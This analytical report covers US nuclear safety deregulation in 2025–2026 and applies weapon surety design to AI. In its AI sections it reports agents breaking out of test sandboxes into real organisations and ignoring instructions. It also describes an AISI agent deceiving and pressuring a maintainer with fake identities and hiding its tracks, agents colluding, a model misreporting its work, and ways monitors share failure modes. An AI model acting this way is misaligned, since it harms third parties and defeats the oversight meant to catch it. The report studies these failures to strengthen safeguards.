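The department does not seem to have published the review of robotic laboratories that the Genesis order required by 22 July 2026. So it is unclear whether officials examined how the laboratories approve experiments designed by software, or only took an inventory of the robots.

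The department has begun to pay for some of the missing safety work. On 8 October it selected four robotics projects and said it expected them to produce "safety practices" as well as software and data, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026). The most relevant is Brookhaven's DART, which will compile a "verified failure atlas" and check whether an experiment's physical and scientific results are right, not just whether the robot completed its movement. Such a check might have caught the A-Lab's errors before publication. Oak Ridge's project includes safety testing and tests that other researchers can repeat independently. Argonne's will develop robots that improve with experience, and SLAC's will automate experiments at large X-ray and electron facilities.

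The laboratories are under pressure to move ahead before this work is finished. Training-course slides hosted by Argonne National Laboratory (2026) quote Darío Gil as promising "an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable", and list robotic laboratories that run around the clock. PNNL wants every experiment it runs to involve some autonomy within five years, according to Labcompare's *In 5 Years, Federal Lab Wants AI to Influence Every Experiment*. It is also investing in "assured autonomy" and setting up a team of specialists in autonomous experiments, which a PNNL official called the "pit crew" (GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Enters a Storming Phase Under the Genesis Mission*). The official said the question was how to move fast "without compromising trust".

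## Looser safety rules and weaker inspection, 2025–2026

The Energy Department was rewriting the safety rules for its weapons sites while the laboratories were letting software run more of their experiments. A memo of 17 October 2025 set out Project Velocity, a review of safety, construction and oversight rules across the weapons complex. The next day another member left the Safety Board, the outside body best placed to challenge the changes, leaving it with only one member.

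### Project Velocity

In the review, officials go through roughly 80 DOE orders to decide which requirements are still necessary and which only add cost and delay. At the January 2026 conference that Wilden covered, Los Alamos director Thom Mason said earlier reforms had dealt with "low-hanging fruit", which the Secretary could change by memo. This time the department wants to drop duplicate reviews and rely more on commercial construction standards than on its own rules. AI would help with the analysis where the hazards allow.

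The review is hard to follow from outside. Mark Davis, who runs operations at Los Alamos, described it to the county council in May 2026 but did not name the orders under review, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). The department's August updates to the surety orders and other directives were probably among the results.

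The laboratory directors have a reasonable complaint. The department wrote many of its rules after particular incidents, and they were politically difficult to remove even if they had stopped being useful. An ordinary office block at Los Alamos is no more dangerous than one in Albuquerque, so there is little reason to build it to a special standard.

Their case is weaker for reviews, because an independent second reviewer may find what the first one missed. Before dropping a review as a duplicate, the department would need to know how often that review had found something new.

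Davis also wants tighter schedules, because people work towards whatever date is on paper. He may be right that spare time tends to get used up, but it also lets a supervisor stop a job without missing a deadline. A deadline was one of the pressures on the people who packed the waste drum that burst in 2014. In one of his examples, Los Alamos saved time without relaxing a safety rule. It widened the entrance to its plutonium facility from two access lanes to five, which cut workers' waiting times by 60%.

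Fewer detailed rules also mean more reliance on experienced staff. In March 2025 the Safety Board reported on three programmes for preventing criticality accidents. It found that contractors were struggling to keep staff, which had affected critical safety controls, and that a less experienced workforce needed stronger requirements and guidance. The NRC Office of the Inspector General, which audits the Board, includes these findings in *The Inspector General’s Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025).

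Mason called the pace of change "breathtaking" but warned that the reforms would last only if the laboratories got more done while still protecting workers, the public, nuclear materials and secrets. If they failed, a future administration could bring the old rules back.

This gives the laboratories only a weak reason to be careful, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a site averaged one serious accident every 20 years under the old rules and averages one every 10 years under the new ones. The chance of getting through the first three years without a serious accident falls only from 86% to 74%. The site would probably have a clean record either way, and managers could easily take that as evidence that the old rules had been unnecessary.

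### The request to relax the worker safety rule

In 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its contractors asked for a permanent exception to parts of 10 CFR Part 851, the worker safety regulation that also applies to robotic laboratories. NNSA's *Application for Permanent Variance to Title 10 Code of Federal Regulations* covers the contractors at all three weapons laboratories, the production plants and the Nevada site.

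Under the exception, the department would no longer approve each contractor's safety programme. A long appendix of detailed requirements would become guidance. Contractors would no longer have to follow certain standards on chemical exposure, respirators, lasers, welding and electrical work. Before taking enforcement action, officials would have to consult the head of the local federal office or whoever approves the facility's safety analysis.

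Contractors would still have to meet Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standards, which cover most private employers. The application also would not change the sections on identifying hazards and on workers' right to refuse dangerous work.

NNSA's best argument is that Part 851 requires contractors to follow old editions of standards, such as a 2017 electrical code and a 2016 list of chemical exposure limits. But the department could fix that by requiring the current editions. NNSA instead wants OSHA's rules to be the minimum, and says Part 851's stricter chemical limits lead to "excessive precautions" compared with industry. OSHA adopted most of its chemical limits in the early 1970s and has called many of them outdated. It also has no comprehensive standard for lasers, and Livermore operates the world's most energetic laser. Some contractors would surely keep using the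 stricter standards voluntarily.

Applicants for such an exception must show that workers would be as safe as under the existing rule. In response, NNSA lists expected benefits, including flexibility, lower costs and less paperwork, and argues that staff could then concentrate on the hazards that matter most. That may be true, but the application includes no injury or exposure figures to support the claim.

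### A Safety Board with one member

The Board's chair, Joyce Connery, retired at the end of January 2025, leaving two members out of five, one short of a quorum. According to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025), Thomas Summers, the acting chair, completed his term on 18 October. The remaining member, Patricia Lee, is serving a term that runs until October 2027. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported in November 2025 that the Senate had received no nominations for the empty seats. The Board had sent the White House a list of candidates.

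With only one member, the Board can't open an investigation or issue a formal recommendation, the only advice the Secretary has to answer in public. Before he left, Summers delegated to senior staff the power to demand reports from the department. It is unclear how long that arrangement can last, since the one-year limit on acting without a quorum passed in January 2026.

The Board's engineers and inspectors kept working, and on 10 October 2025 the Board published a review of the Los Alamos plutonium facility, whose earthquake risk it had flagged in 2009. Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the review found some safety arguments rested on assumptions nobody could verify. The department had delayed improvements to the sealed gloveboxes and to fire protection during an earthquake while upgrading the building to make 30 plutonium pits a year. The Board suggested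 prioritizing the safety projects.

Part of the disagreement is technical. The Board wants fans and filters that would keep working after an accident and clean the air before it leaves the building. The department prefers to rely on the building itself to contain the contamination. That approach needs no electricity, which is an advantage after an earthquake, but it may let unfiltered air escape. A full Board could have issued its concerns as a recommendation, which the Secretary would have had to answer.

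The clearest lapse in inspection was the department's own. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, NNSA sent most of its federal staff home while its contractors continued nuclear work. Six of its seven field offices eventually kept some "facility representatives", the federal employees who watch that work in person. But the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Energy Secretary Chris Wright in an April letter that the representatives' remaining duties did not always match the amount of work going on. Some contractors did significant work with little day-to-day federal observation. The Board's own inspectors stayed at their posts. The letter doesn't mention any accident, and in it the Board advised the department to plan better for the next shutdown.

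The Board also struggled to find out what Project Velocity would change. In a 17 March 2026 letter, it told Wright it could not identify which safety standards the department planned to review that year, because of "apparent recent changes" in how officials managed and announced revisions. It asked for a briefing and urged the department to keep letting safety experts comment on drafts, ExchangeMonitor reports. The department can change its orders without consulting the public, so this internal review may be the only chance for someone outside the drafting team to find a mistake.

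That summer the Board's chair complained to Congress about access. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), an article about the Nevada site, reports that the Board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. The missing schedules are especially serious in Nevada because the Board has no resident inspectors there, and without a schedule its staff can't plan to travel to the site for the day of a dangerous experiment.

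Some secrecy about such schedules is reasonable, but inspectors can hold clearances, and Congress had confirmed the Board's right of access in 2019. With only one member, the Board had much less power to insist on access than it had during the 2018 dispute.

### Did the department loosen weapon surety?

On 5 August 2026 the Department of Energy approved new editions of its surety orders, including the main order, DOE O 452.1G, and *DOE O 452.6B* (Department of Energy, 2026), which covers work with the Department of War. The main order states its purpose in almost the same words as its 2023 predecessor, *DOE O 452.1F, Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (catalogue entry by Squires, 2023). The 2009 edition also had nearly the same sentence, so the wording is poor evidence of whether the safety rules were loosened.

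The numerical limits are better evidence. The department has not relaxed those for normal and abnormal environments, which are still the ones Walske set in 1968. It is unclear whether the department relaxed anything else in the main order. The catalogue marks the 2023 edition as needing a "crosswalk" when the department revises it, presumably a table showing what happened to each old requirement. If the department published that table, outsiders could check whether it had relaxed any other requirements.

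The Department of Energy did loosen the companion order on work with nuclear explosives. *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) requires fewer safety evaluations than the 2020 version it replaced.

| Subject | 2020 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings for work on nuclear explosives | Every building needs approval based partly on an independent safety evaluation | Required only for weapons whose "safety theme" is not intact |
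| Transport | Every shipping arrangement needs a safety evaluation | Exempt if the safety theme is intact and the weapon is certified for conditions at least as severe as the journey's |
| A weapon in an unexpected condition | Stop work; if the three responsible specialists disagree about whether the weapon is abnormal, treat it as abnormal | Stop work; no stated rule for a disagreement |
| Two-person rule | Required | Required |

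A safety theme is the combination of barriers, strong links and weak links that keeps a particular design safe. A complete warhead has this protection built in, but technicians may remove some of it when they take the warhead apart, so safety then depends more on the building. The department has therefore concentrated its evaluations on the more vulnerable weapons, which is consistent with its long-standing preference for passive design features.

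But a good building still helps protect an intact weapon, because it can stop an accident before it reaches the strong links. If nobody evaluates the building for this purpose, the safety case depends more on parts inside the weapon, some of which are old. Strong links also don't keep fire away from the high explosive, which could scatter plutonium without any nuclear yield.

Other safeguards limit the effect of the change. The 2026 order still controls ignition sources and flammable materials wherever people work on nuclear explosives, and it lets officials request an evaluation of an exempt operation. Separate nuclear safety rules cover the buildings. The old rule for disagreements between specialists may also survive in lower-level procedures, but it would have been sensible to keep it in the order itself because it resolved doubt in favour of caution.

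The new orders contain careless editing errors. The one on nuclear explosive safety cites a paragraph for annual training, but that paragraph now covers transport. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 452.3A* (2026), on managing the weapons complex, cites editions of the surety orders that the department replaced many years ago. These errors are probably harmless, but a reviewer from outside the drafting team might have caught them.

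### The rules for experimental reactors

The most drastic cuts were to the rules for experimental reactors that private companies are building. These rules are separate from the weapons rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to approve at least three reactors, with the goal of starting sustained chain reactions in them by 4 July 2026. Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear energy office under Biden, said construction of a research reactor usually takes at least two years.

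NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported in January that the department had rewritten more than a dozen orders for these reactors. By NPR's count, the department had cut over 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original length. It had shared the new orders with the companies but not with the public. It published them in February, after NPR filed a freedom of information request.

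Much of the missing text could have been repetition, so the page count alone doesn't show that the reactors are less safe. Some specific changes are more worrying. The department stopped requiring a designated engineer for each critical safety system, weakened groundwater protection, and raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation.

It also dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, under which operators keep radiation doses below the legal limit whenever they reasonably can. Without it, a company could build thinner shielding or let people work longer shifts near the reactor. Specialists disagree about the change. Huff thinks the principle is worth reconsidering because managers have often applied it too strictly. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, accepts that the principle cost the industry money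 but doesn't think it caused serious problems.

The secrecy is harder to defend. Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said that relaxing standards in secret was a poor way to win the public trust that nuclear power needs. The Department of Energy replied that the changes would encourage innovation "without jeopardizing safety", and that the early copies were part of revising the rules with the companies. But the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers. The department's *NE O 470.1* (2025), dated August 2025, about five months before NPR's report, appears to be one of the rewritten orders.

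In NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, says the department is "slashing the procedures" that would normally test whether a reactor is safe. He blames the deadline. Wright had recently promised several working reactors before the Fourth of July, describing this as "speed" and "innovation."

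### Whether AI caused the changes

The evidence mostly points to weapons production and the reactor deadline, rather than AI, as the reasons for the looser rules. The laboratory directors proposed judging Project Velocity by whether it helped them deliver weapons such as the W93 warhead and the B61-13 bomb more efficiently. The request for an exception to the worker safety rule cites a presidential order on deregulation and an NNSA memo on modernisation, and does not mention AI. The timing also fits, since the October memo came five weeks before the Genesis Mission began and the laboratories had been asking for lighter oversight since the 1990s.

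In January 2026 NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said the agency was "no longer defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and was focusing on weapons production. By August he was telling an interviewer that it had always been a production organisation (Salem 2026, *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’*). He called the science of stewardship essential but said it had come "at the expense of production". He justified the new urgency by citing the growth of other countries' arsenals, especially China's.

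AI indirectly influenced the reactor programme. Amazon, Google and Meta support the new designs and want them to supply electricity for AI one day. That demand helps explain the investment in small reactors, but the President set the deadline, and several of the designs could find other customers, including military bases.

AI may have more effect on how the department applies the new rules. If AI-assisted analysis replaces some of the reviews that Project Velocity removes, somebody will have to check that the analysis works for unusual accidents. AI projects could also benefit from any faster approvals for new buildings and equipment, even though warhead schedules were the reason for the change.

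At the weapons sites, AI for science ranks below warhead work. The Department of Energy's August order on managing the complex directs the sites to accept other work only in ways that do not impede the weapons mission. If a civilian Genesis project and a warhead programme needed the same computer or engineers, the Genesis project would have to wait.

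## Applying nuclear weapon safety design to AI systems

Surety rules bind only people who work on nuclear weapons, but the design principles could apply more widely. Donnell wrote of assured safety for a "high-consequence system", a term that covers more than warheads. In 2026 AI developers had a practical reason to want similar assurance, because agents in their tests were breaking into real organisations' systems.

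### Proposals to borrow from the nuclear industry

Researchers who borrow ideas about AI from the nuclear industry seem to draw mostly on power stations, not weapons. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) uses the word "surety", but for any method of gaining confidence that a product will not fail. Its examples include fixing faults before release, detecting failures as they happen and penalising firms that sell faulty products. It also contrasts makers of self-driving cars, who can put a few vehicles on the road and learn from them, with operators of nuclear plants, who have to estimate the risks before they start a plant.

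*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) proposes "defense in depth", the nuclear industry's practice of using several layers of protection so that no single cause can defeat them all. According to the paper, many specific nuclear measures do not carry over to AI, where spare hardware helps less and safeguard failure rates are harder to estimate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) models government tests of whether an AI system could help someone make a weapon on reactor testing. It also cites chemical plants that automatically inject a neutraliser when they detect someone extracting a dangerous chemical without permission. But it acknowledges that AI changes too quickly for ordinary licensing to work well, and suggests presuming developers partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause serious harm.

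*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI that companies use internally, cites two Air Force instructions on nuclear surety, one of them about detecting tampering.

It makes sense to start with reactors because a reactor runs all day with operators watching it, much like a commercial AI service. A warhead sits idle for decades and has to be safe even if nobody is watching, so weapon design is a stricter model for AI, though in some ways a less natural one.

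### Isolation

A barrier in a nuclear weapon keeps energy out, whereas AI developers usually want to keep the model in, so they run it in a "sandbox", a restricted computing environment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the argument that a sandboxed system can affect the world only through a few intended channels and cannot do unacceptable harm through them. The paper rates this argument as strong in practicality and in the maximum assurance it could give, but weak in scalability. The argument would get weaker because a more capable model can do more through the same channel, and customers want models with many channels.

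An AI model can also search for gaps in its containment, which a fire cannot do to a steel barrier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. This is a sensible test, but while aviation fuel burns no hotter than it did when Sandia designed its first strong links, a stronger model may later find a gap that today's models missed.

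Sometimes the barrier is missing. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 sessions from its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left them connected to the internet, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The first cases occurred in April, and Anthropic noticed them in July.

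The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, which made the error worse. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

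That is a fair description of the cause, but surety engineers would not accept it as a defence of the design, because they start by assuming that someone will eventually connect the wrong cable. Once the isolation was gone, only the models' judgment could prevent a break-in, and it was inconsistent. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, while another recognised that its target was probably real and carried on. An automatic check that the environment could not reach an outside address would have been a better second safeguard.

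The Energy Department's order of preference for safeguards applies quite well to AI systems. OpenAI has decided to train its frontier models with no live internet access, which removes the hazard. A sandbox is an engineered barrier. An instruction to the model is equivalent to a written procedure, which is the last resort. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from April 2026 in which an instruction failed. OpenAI told a group of agents to complete a workbook using only local files, but they had trouble sharing the files, so one of them uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link.

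### Incompatibility

A strong link opens only for a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce. A language model receives instructions as ordinary text, the same form as the emails, web pages and computer code it processes. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document, and the model may follow it when reading the document. The old ready/safe switches had a similar weakness because they ran on the aircraft's own voltage.

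The nearest counterpart to a unique signal would be a lock outside the model. For example, before an agent could publish software or move money, a named person would have to approve that exact action with a digital signature. The agent should never hold the signing key, just as the equipment between the crew and the strong link should never store the unique signal.

Requiring a specific authorisation signal works for a short list of actions, but no single signal identifies authorised use of AI more broadly. Only the President can authorise the use of a nuclear weapon, and the order would have a known form. A commercial model receives requests from millions of people, and a doctor and a poisoner may ask identically worded questions about a toxin. Requiring a person to approve every step would not help much either, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them.

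An agent might also try to obtain the signal, which an accident does not do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found such a case in July 2026 after giving an agent a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created several fake identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

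The maintainer rejected the code. Scientific American reports that AISI called the incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

The unique signal can be public because it only has to be unlikely to occur by chance. An approval signal for an AI agent also has to be hard to forge or to obtain by persuasion, so it is closer to a use-control feature than to a safety feature.

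### Inoperability

A weak link fails in a fire because its material melts, and Donnell's definition requires that kind of basis in physics or chemistry. Software has no equivalent physical property, so a program runs as well in a dangerous situation as in a safe one until something else stops it.

Developers therefore have to build the stopping mechanism themselves. OpenAI's monitoring automatically halts a training job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*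 (2026).

These are active measures, so they need a working monitor, a network that carries the order and, in some cases, a person who is awake. They also have to work in time, as a weak link does in a fire. An agent that takes one action every five seconds could take seven more after the order to stop, and 360 while staff spend half an hour investigating. That may not matter if the agent is searching the web, but it could copy a password to an outside server in a single action.

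Stopping runs quickly helps little if detection is slow. AISI staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

AI models are also harder to disable than warheads because they can be copied. A melted capacitor disables the only warhead it could have fired, but deleting one copy of a model leaves the others running. If someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer cannot disable the stolen copy.

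The Department of Energy wants its researchers to pursue technology that would make a weapon impossible to use without authorisation unless someone remanufactured it. The closest AI equivalent would be to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions changing a model's training to limit its capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone who stole such a model would have to retrain it on the few missing subjects, though this is probably much easier than rebuilding a warhead.

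A developer can get closer to a passive safeguard with permissions that expire. Suppose an agent's access to a computer lapsed every ten minutes unless a separate system renewed it. If that system crashed, the agent would lose access within ten minutes. This design still relies on software to enforce the time limit, but its most common failures would be safe.

Nuclear weapon safety design applies best to AI systems that control physical equipment. For example, a relief valve on a heated tube in a robotic laboratory opens at the same pressure regardless of which AI model wrote the recipe.

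### Two safeguards built on the same model

OpenAI's monitoring system has two stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each token, or small piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If the investigator is a copy of the model it is investigating, or a closely related model, both may fail for the same reason.

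If an agent mistakes a real company for part of an exercise, as the Claude models did, a second copy that reads the agent's reasoning may well find it convincing, because the same training produced both. A hidden instruction that takes control of the agent could also take control of the copy checking its work. Sandia's designers avoid this kind of shared failure by giving a weapon's two strong links different mechanisms and different signal patterns.

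The effect can be large. Suppose the agent does something seriously wrong in one task in 100, and the monitor misses one in 100 of the wrong actions in its tests. Multiplying the two gives one undetected failure in 10,000 tasks. But if the monitor shares the misunderstanding behind half of the agent's errors and misses all of those, the rate is about one in 200. Tests that used errors invented by people would not reveal this, so developers would need to test the monitor on mistakes the agent had made.

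Using a model from another company should help, but that model might have been trained on much of the same text, so its independence needs to be measured.

Copies of a model can also work together, unlike two strong links. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them.

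Safeguards of a different kind worked better. General security monitoring alerted AISI when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. That monitoring did not rely on the agent's explanation of what it was doing. The human maintainer was a second, unrelated safeguard. AISI admitted that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

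### What "always" means for a product

A warhead can stay locked for 40 years and still meet the "always" requirement, which applies to a single occasion that everyone hopes will never come. A commercial model has customers every minute, so for its developer "always" means roughly that the model does any legitimate task promptly and well. Each safeguard can therefore delay or block work that someone is paying for.

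OpenAI estimated that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. Help Net Security also reports that stricter security for research caused significant costs and delays. Managers see the added expense and delay at once but cannot see the accidents the safeguards prevented. Customers may also push for "always", much as the armed services did, since a chemist can try a competitor if the model refuses a harmless question.

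AI developers can nevertheless accept far more failures of "always" for the sake of caution than weapon designers at Los Alamos could. Nobody can correct a dud after launch, but a user who gets a refusal can explain the request or ask a person for help.

Safety and usefulness also coincide at times. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cancellation a normal product decision, saying the model would not have been good for users.

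The conflict is sharper when the same trait makes a model both useful and dangerous. Customers value an agent that keeps trying when a problem is hard, but AISI's agents overstepped while persistently trying to complete their assigned task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

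### Ten runs in 122

AISI ran its cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or about 8%. The rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The surety limit for a weapon in an accident is one in a million. AISI's figure is about 82,000 times as high, but the two figures measure very different things.

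AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous behaviour. A comparable weapon test would leave the barrier open and remove a strong link. The 8% therefore describes the models' behaviour without some of their usual safeguards, not the complete product's failure rate.

The surety limit also applies to nuclear detonations, whereas AISI counted actions outside the scope of its test and found no real-world harm from them. With no harm in 122 independent runs, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 2.4% at 95% confidence. That is about 24,000 times the surety limit, so even a perfect result could not have shown that the limit was met.

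These runs were not fully independent either, because later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The 8% figure therefore shouldn't be treated as a stable property of the models.

The three incidents in Anthropic's review involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, even though Mythos 5 was among the models. Presumably most of those runs had no open route to the internet, so the low rate probably reflects the set-up and is little guide to how a model behaves when such a route is open.

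AISI's result is still useful for design. Sandia wanted each safety subsystem to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Under AISI's conditions, Mythos 5's own restraint failed in about one in five runs, so a designer could rely on it very little as a safeguard. If every such failure could lead to a catastrophe, the other safeguards together would have to fail less than once in 200,000 demands to meet the one-in-a-million limit.

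One in a million may also be the wrong limit for AI. The United States had only 32 nuclear weapon accidents in 30 years, but a company's AI agents might carry out ten million tasks a day. If one task in a million failed, the company would have ten failures a day. That would be an excellent record if the failures were misdirected emails, but it would be intolerable if they were attacks on a power grid.

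### Safety cases before training

Nobody can test for such low probabilities directly, so developers need an argument that connects the tests they can do to the safety they claim. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe for a particular use. Feakins and colleagues trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI and argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

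Sandia does something similar for each weapon. Its engineers write a specification explaining how the barriers and links meet the safety requirements, and independent assessors review the design. The engineers can base much of their argument on the known behaviour of materials.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases rely mostly on tests done at the end of development. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which they say are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout the design process, not because test planes didn't crash. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document written to justify a decision already made.

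They also discuss the AI researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is a persuasive description of good practice, but it does not remove Greenblatt's worry, because people who want to release a model will still look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it is not.

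On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

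The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the guidelines, which say that developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring of it. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and have a system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run.

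The proposal's greatest strength is that it applies early. The summer's incidents happened during testing, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. Several of the measures, such as the unalterable transcripts, are also specific enough for an inspector to verify. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how employees or customers later use the model.

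A more basic difficulty is the evidence that a safety case relies on. In July OpenAI reported that a model in limited internal use had failed in new ways that its existing tests had missed. A safety case based on those tests would have missed them too. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. This is good practice, but it means that part of the evidence came from letting the model fail.

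By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It acknowledged that this slowed releases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both bodies are part of OpenAI's structure, so they do not provide the outside check that Congress wanted when it created the Safety Board.

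The blogger thezvi thought OpenAI's September guidelines might not be enough, but would be a huge improvement if the company carried them out in full. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a safety standards body by early 2027. AI has no agreed equivalent of Walske's numerical limits, so such a body could help by settling what developers must prove in a safety case.

OpenAI later proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, because a company that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

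## Applying the two-person rule and staff screening to AI companies

Some employees of AI companies can copy a model's weights, start a training run or switch off a safeguard, and they increasingly use AI agents to act for them. The Energy Department's two-person rule and Human Reliability Program do not bind these companies, but some have adopted parts of both. A second person is a check only if they understand the action, see it in time and can refuse.

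### Access to model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND proposed a scale of security levels, with Security Level 5 the highest. RAND advised companies to start by giving fewer people access to the weights, setting up insider threat programmes and having outsiders simulate attacks.

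Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described a two-party system for controlling access to model weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

The second person can refuse the request before the employee gets access. It is harder to judge whether they understand it, because they read a stated reason and may not know which commands the employee will run afterwards. After approval, the employee may also work alone until the permission expires, whereas a technician working on a warhead always has a second person present.

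The two-party system is mainly a defence against stolen accounts. Anthropic wrote that it makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. The 2025 standard covered "basic" insiders, meaning staff without access to systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a group that included anyone who could request temporary access and therefore the people who use the two-party system. The nuclear rule exists largely to guard against dishonest insiders. A second approval would also hinder a dishonest engineer at an AI company, but Anthropic did not claim strong protection against one.

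Others have since tried to work out what Security Level 5 would require. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach it, with personnel security as one of five needs. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that a task force of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, began writing a standard. The resulting *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with more vetting and monitoring at the higher ones.

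Companies may not have reached that level. In the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, one commentator estimated that they were at about level 3, which should hinder criminals and insiders but not hostile states.

Two-party access also protects only what a company can lock up, so it doesn't cover what employees tell their friends. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a research method can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

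### Training runs and safeguards

A large training run uses so much computing power that one person could hardly start it in secret, so a second signature would add little by itself. A more likely failure is that everyone involved believes the environment is isolated when it isn't, as the crews at Minot all thought they were handling dummy warheads. A useful second approver would come from outside the team and know which tools and network connections the model will have. There should be time for this check, because companies plan such runs in advance.

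AI companies do sometimes refuse to go ahead with a run, even though refusing is expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff stop risky activity but does not mention needing a second person's approval to start a run. OpenAI also does not specify whether one member of its safety, security or research teams can pause the activity alone after a serious alert. OpenAI should allow this, because requiring a second signature to stop a run in the middle of the night would make the company less safe.

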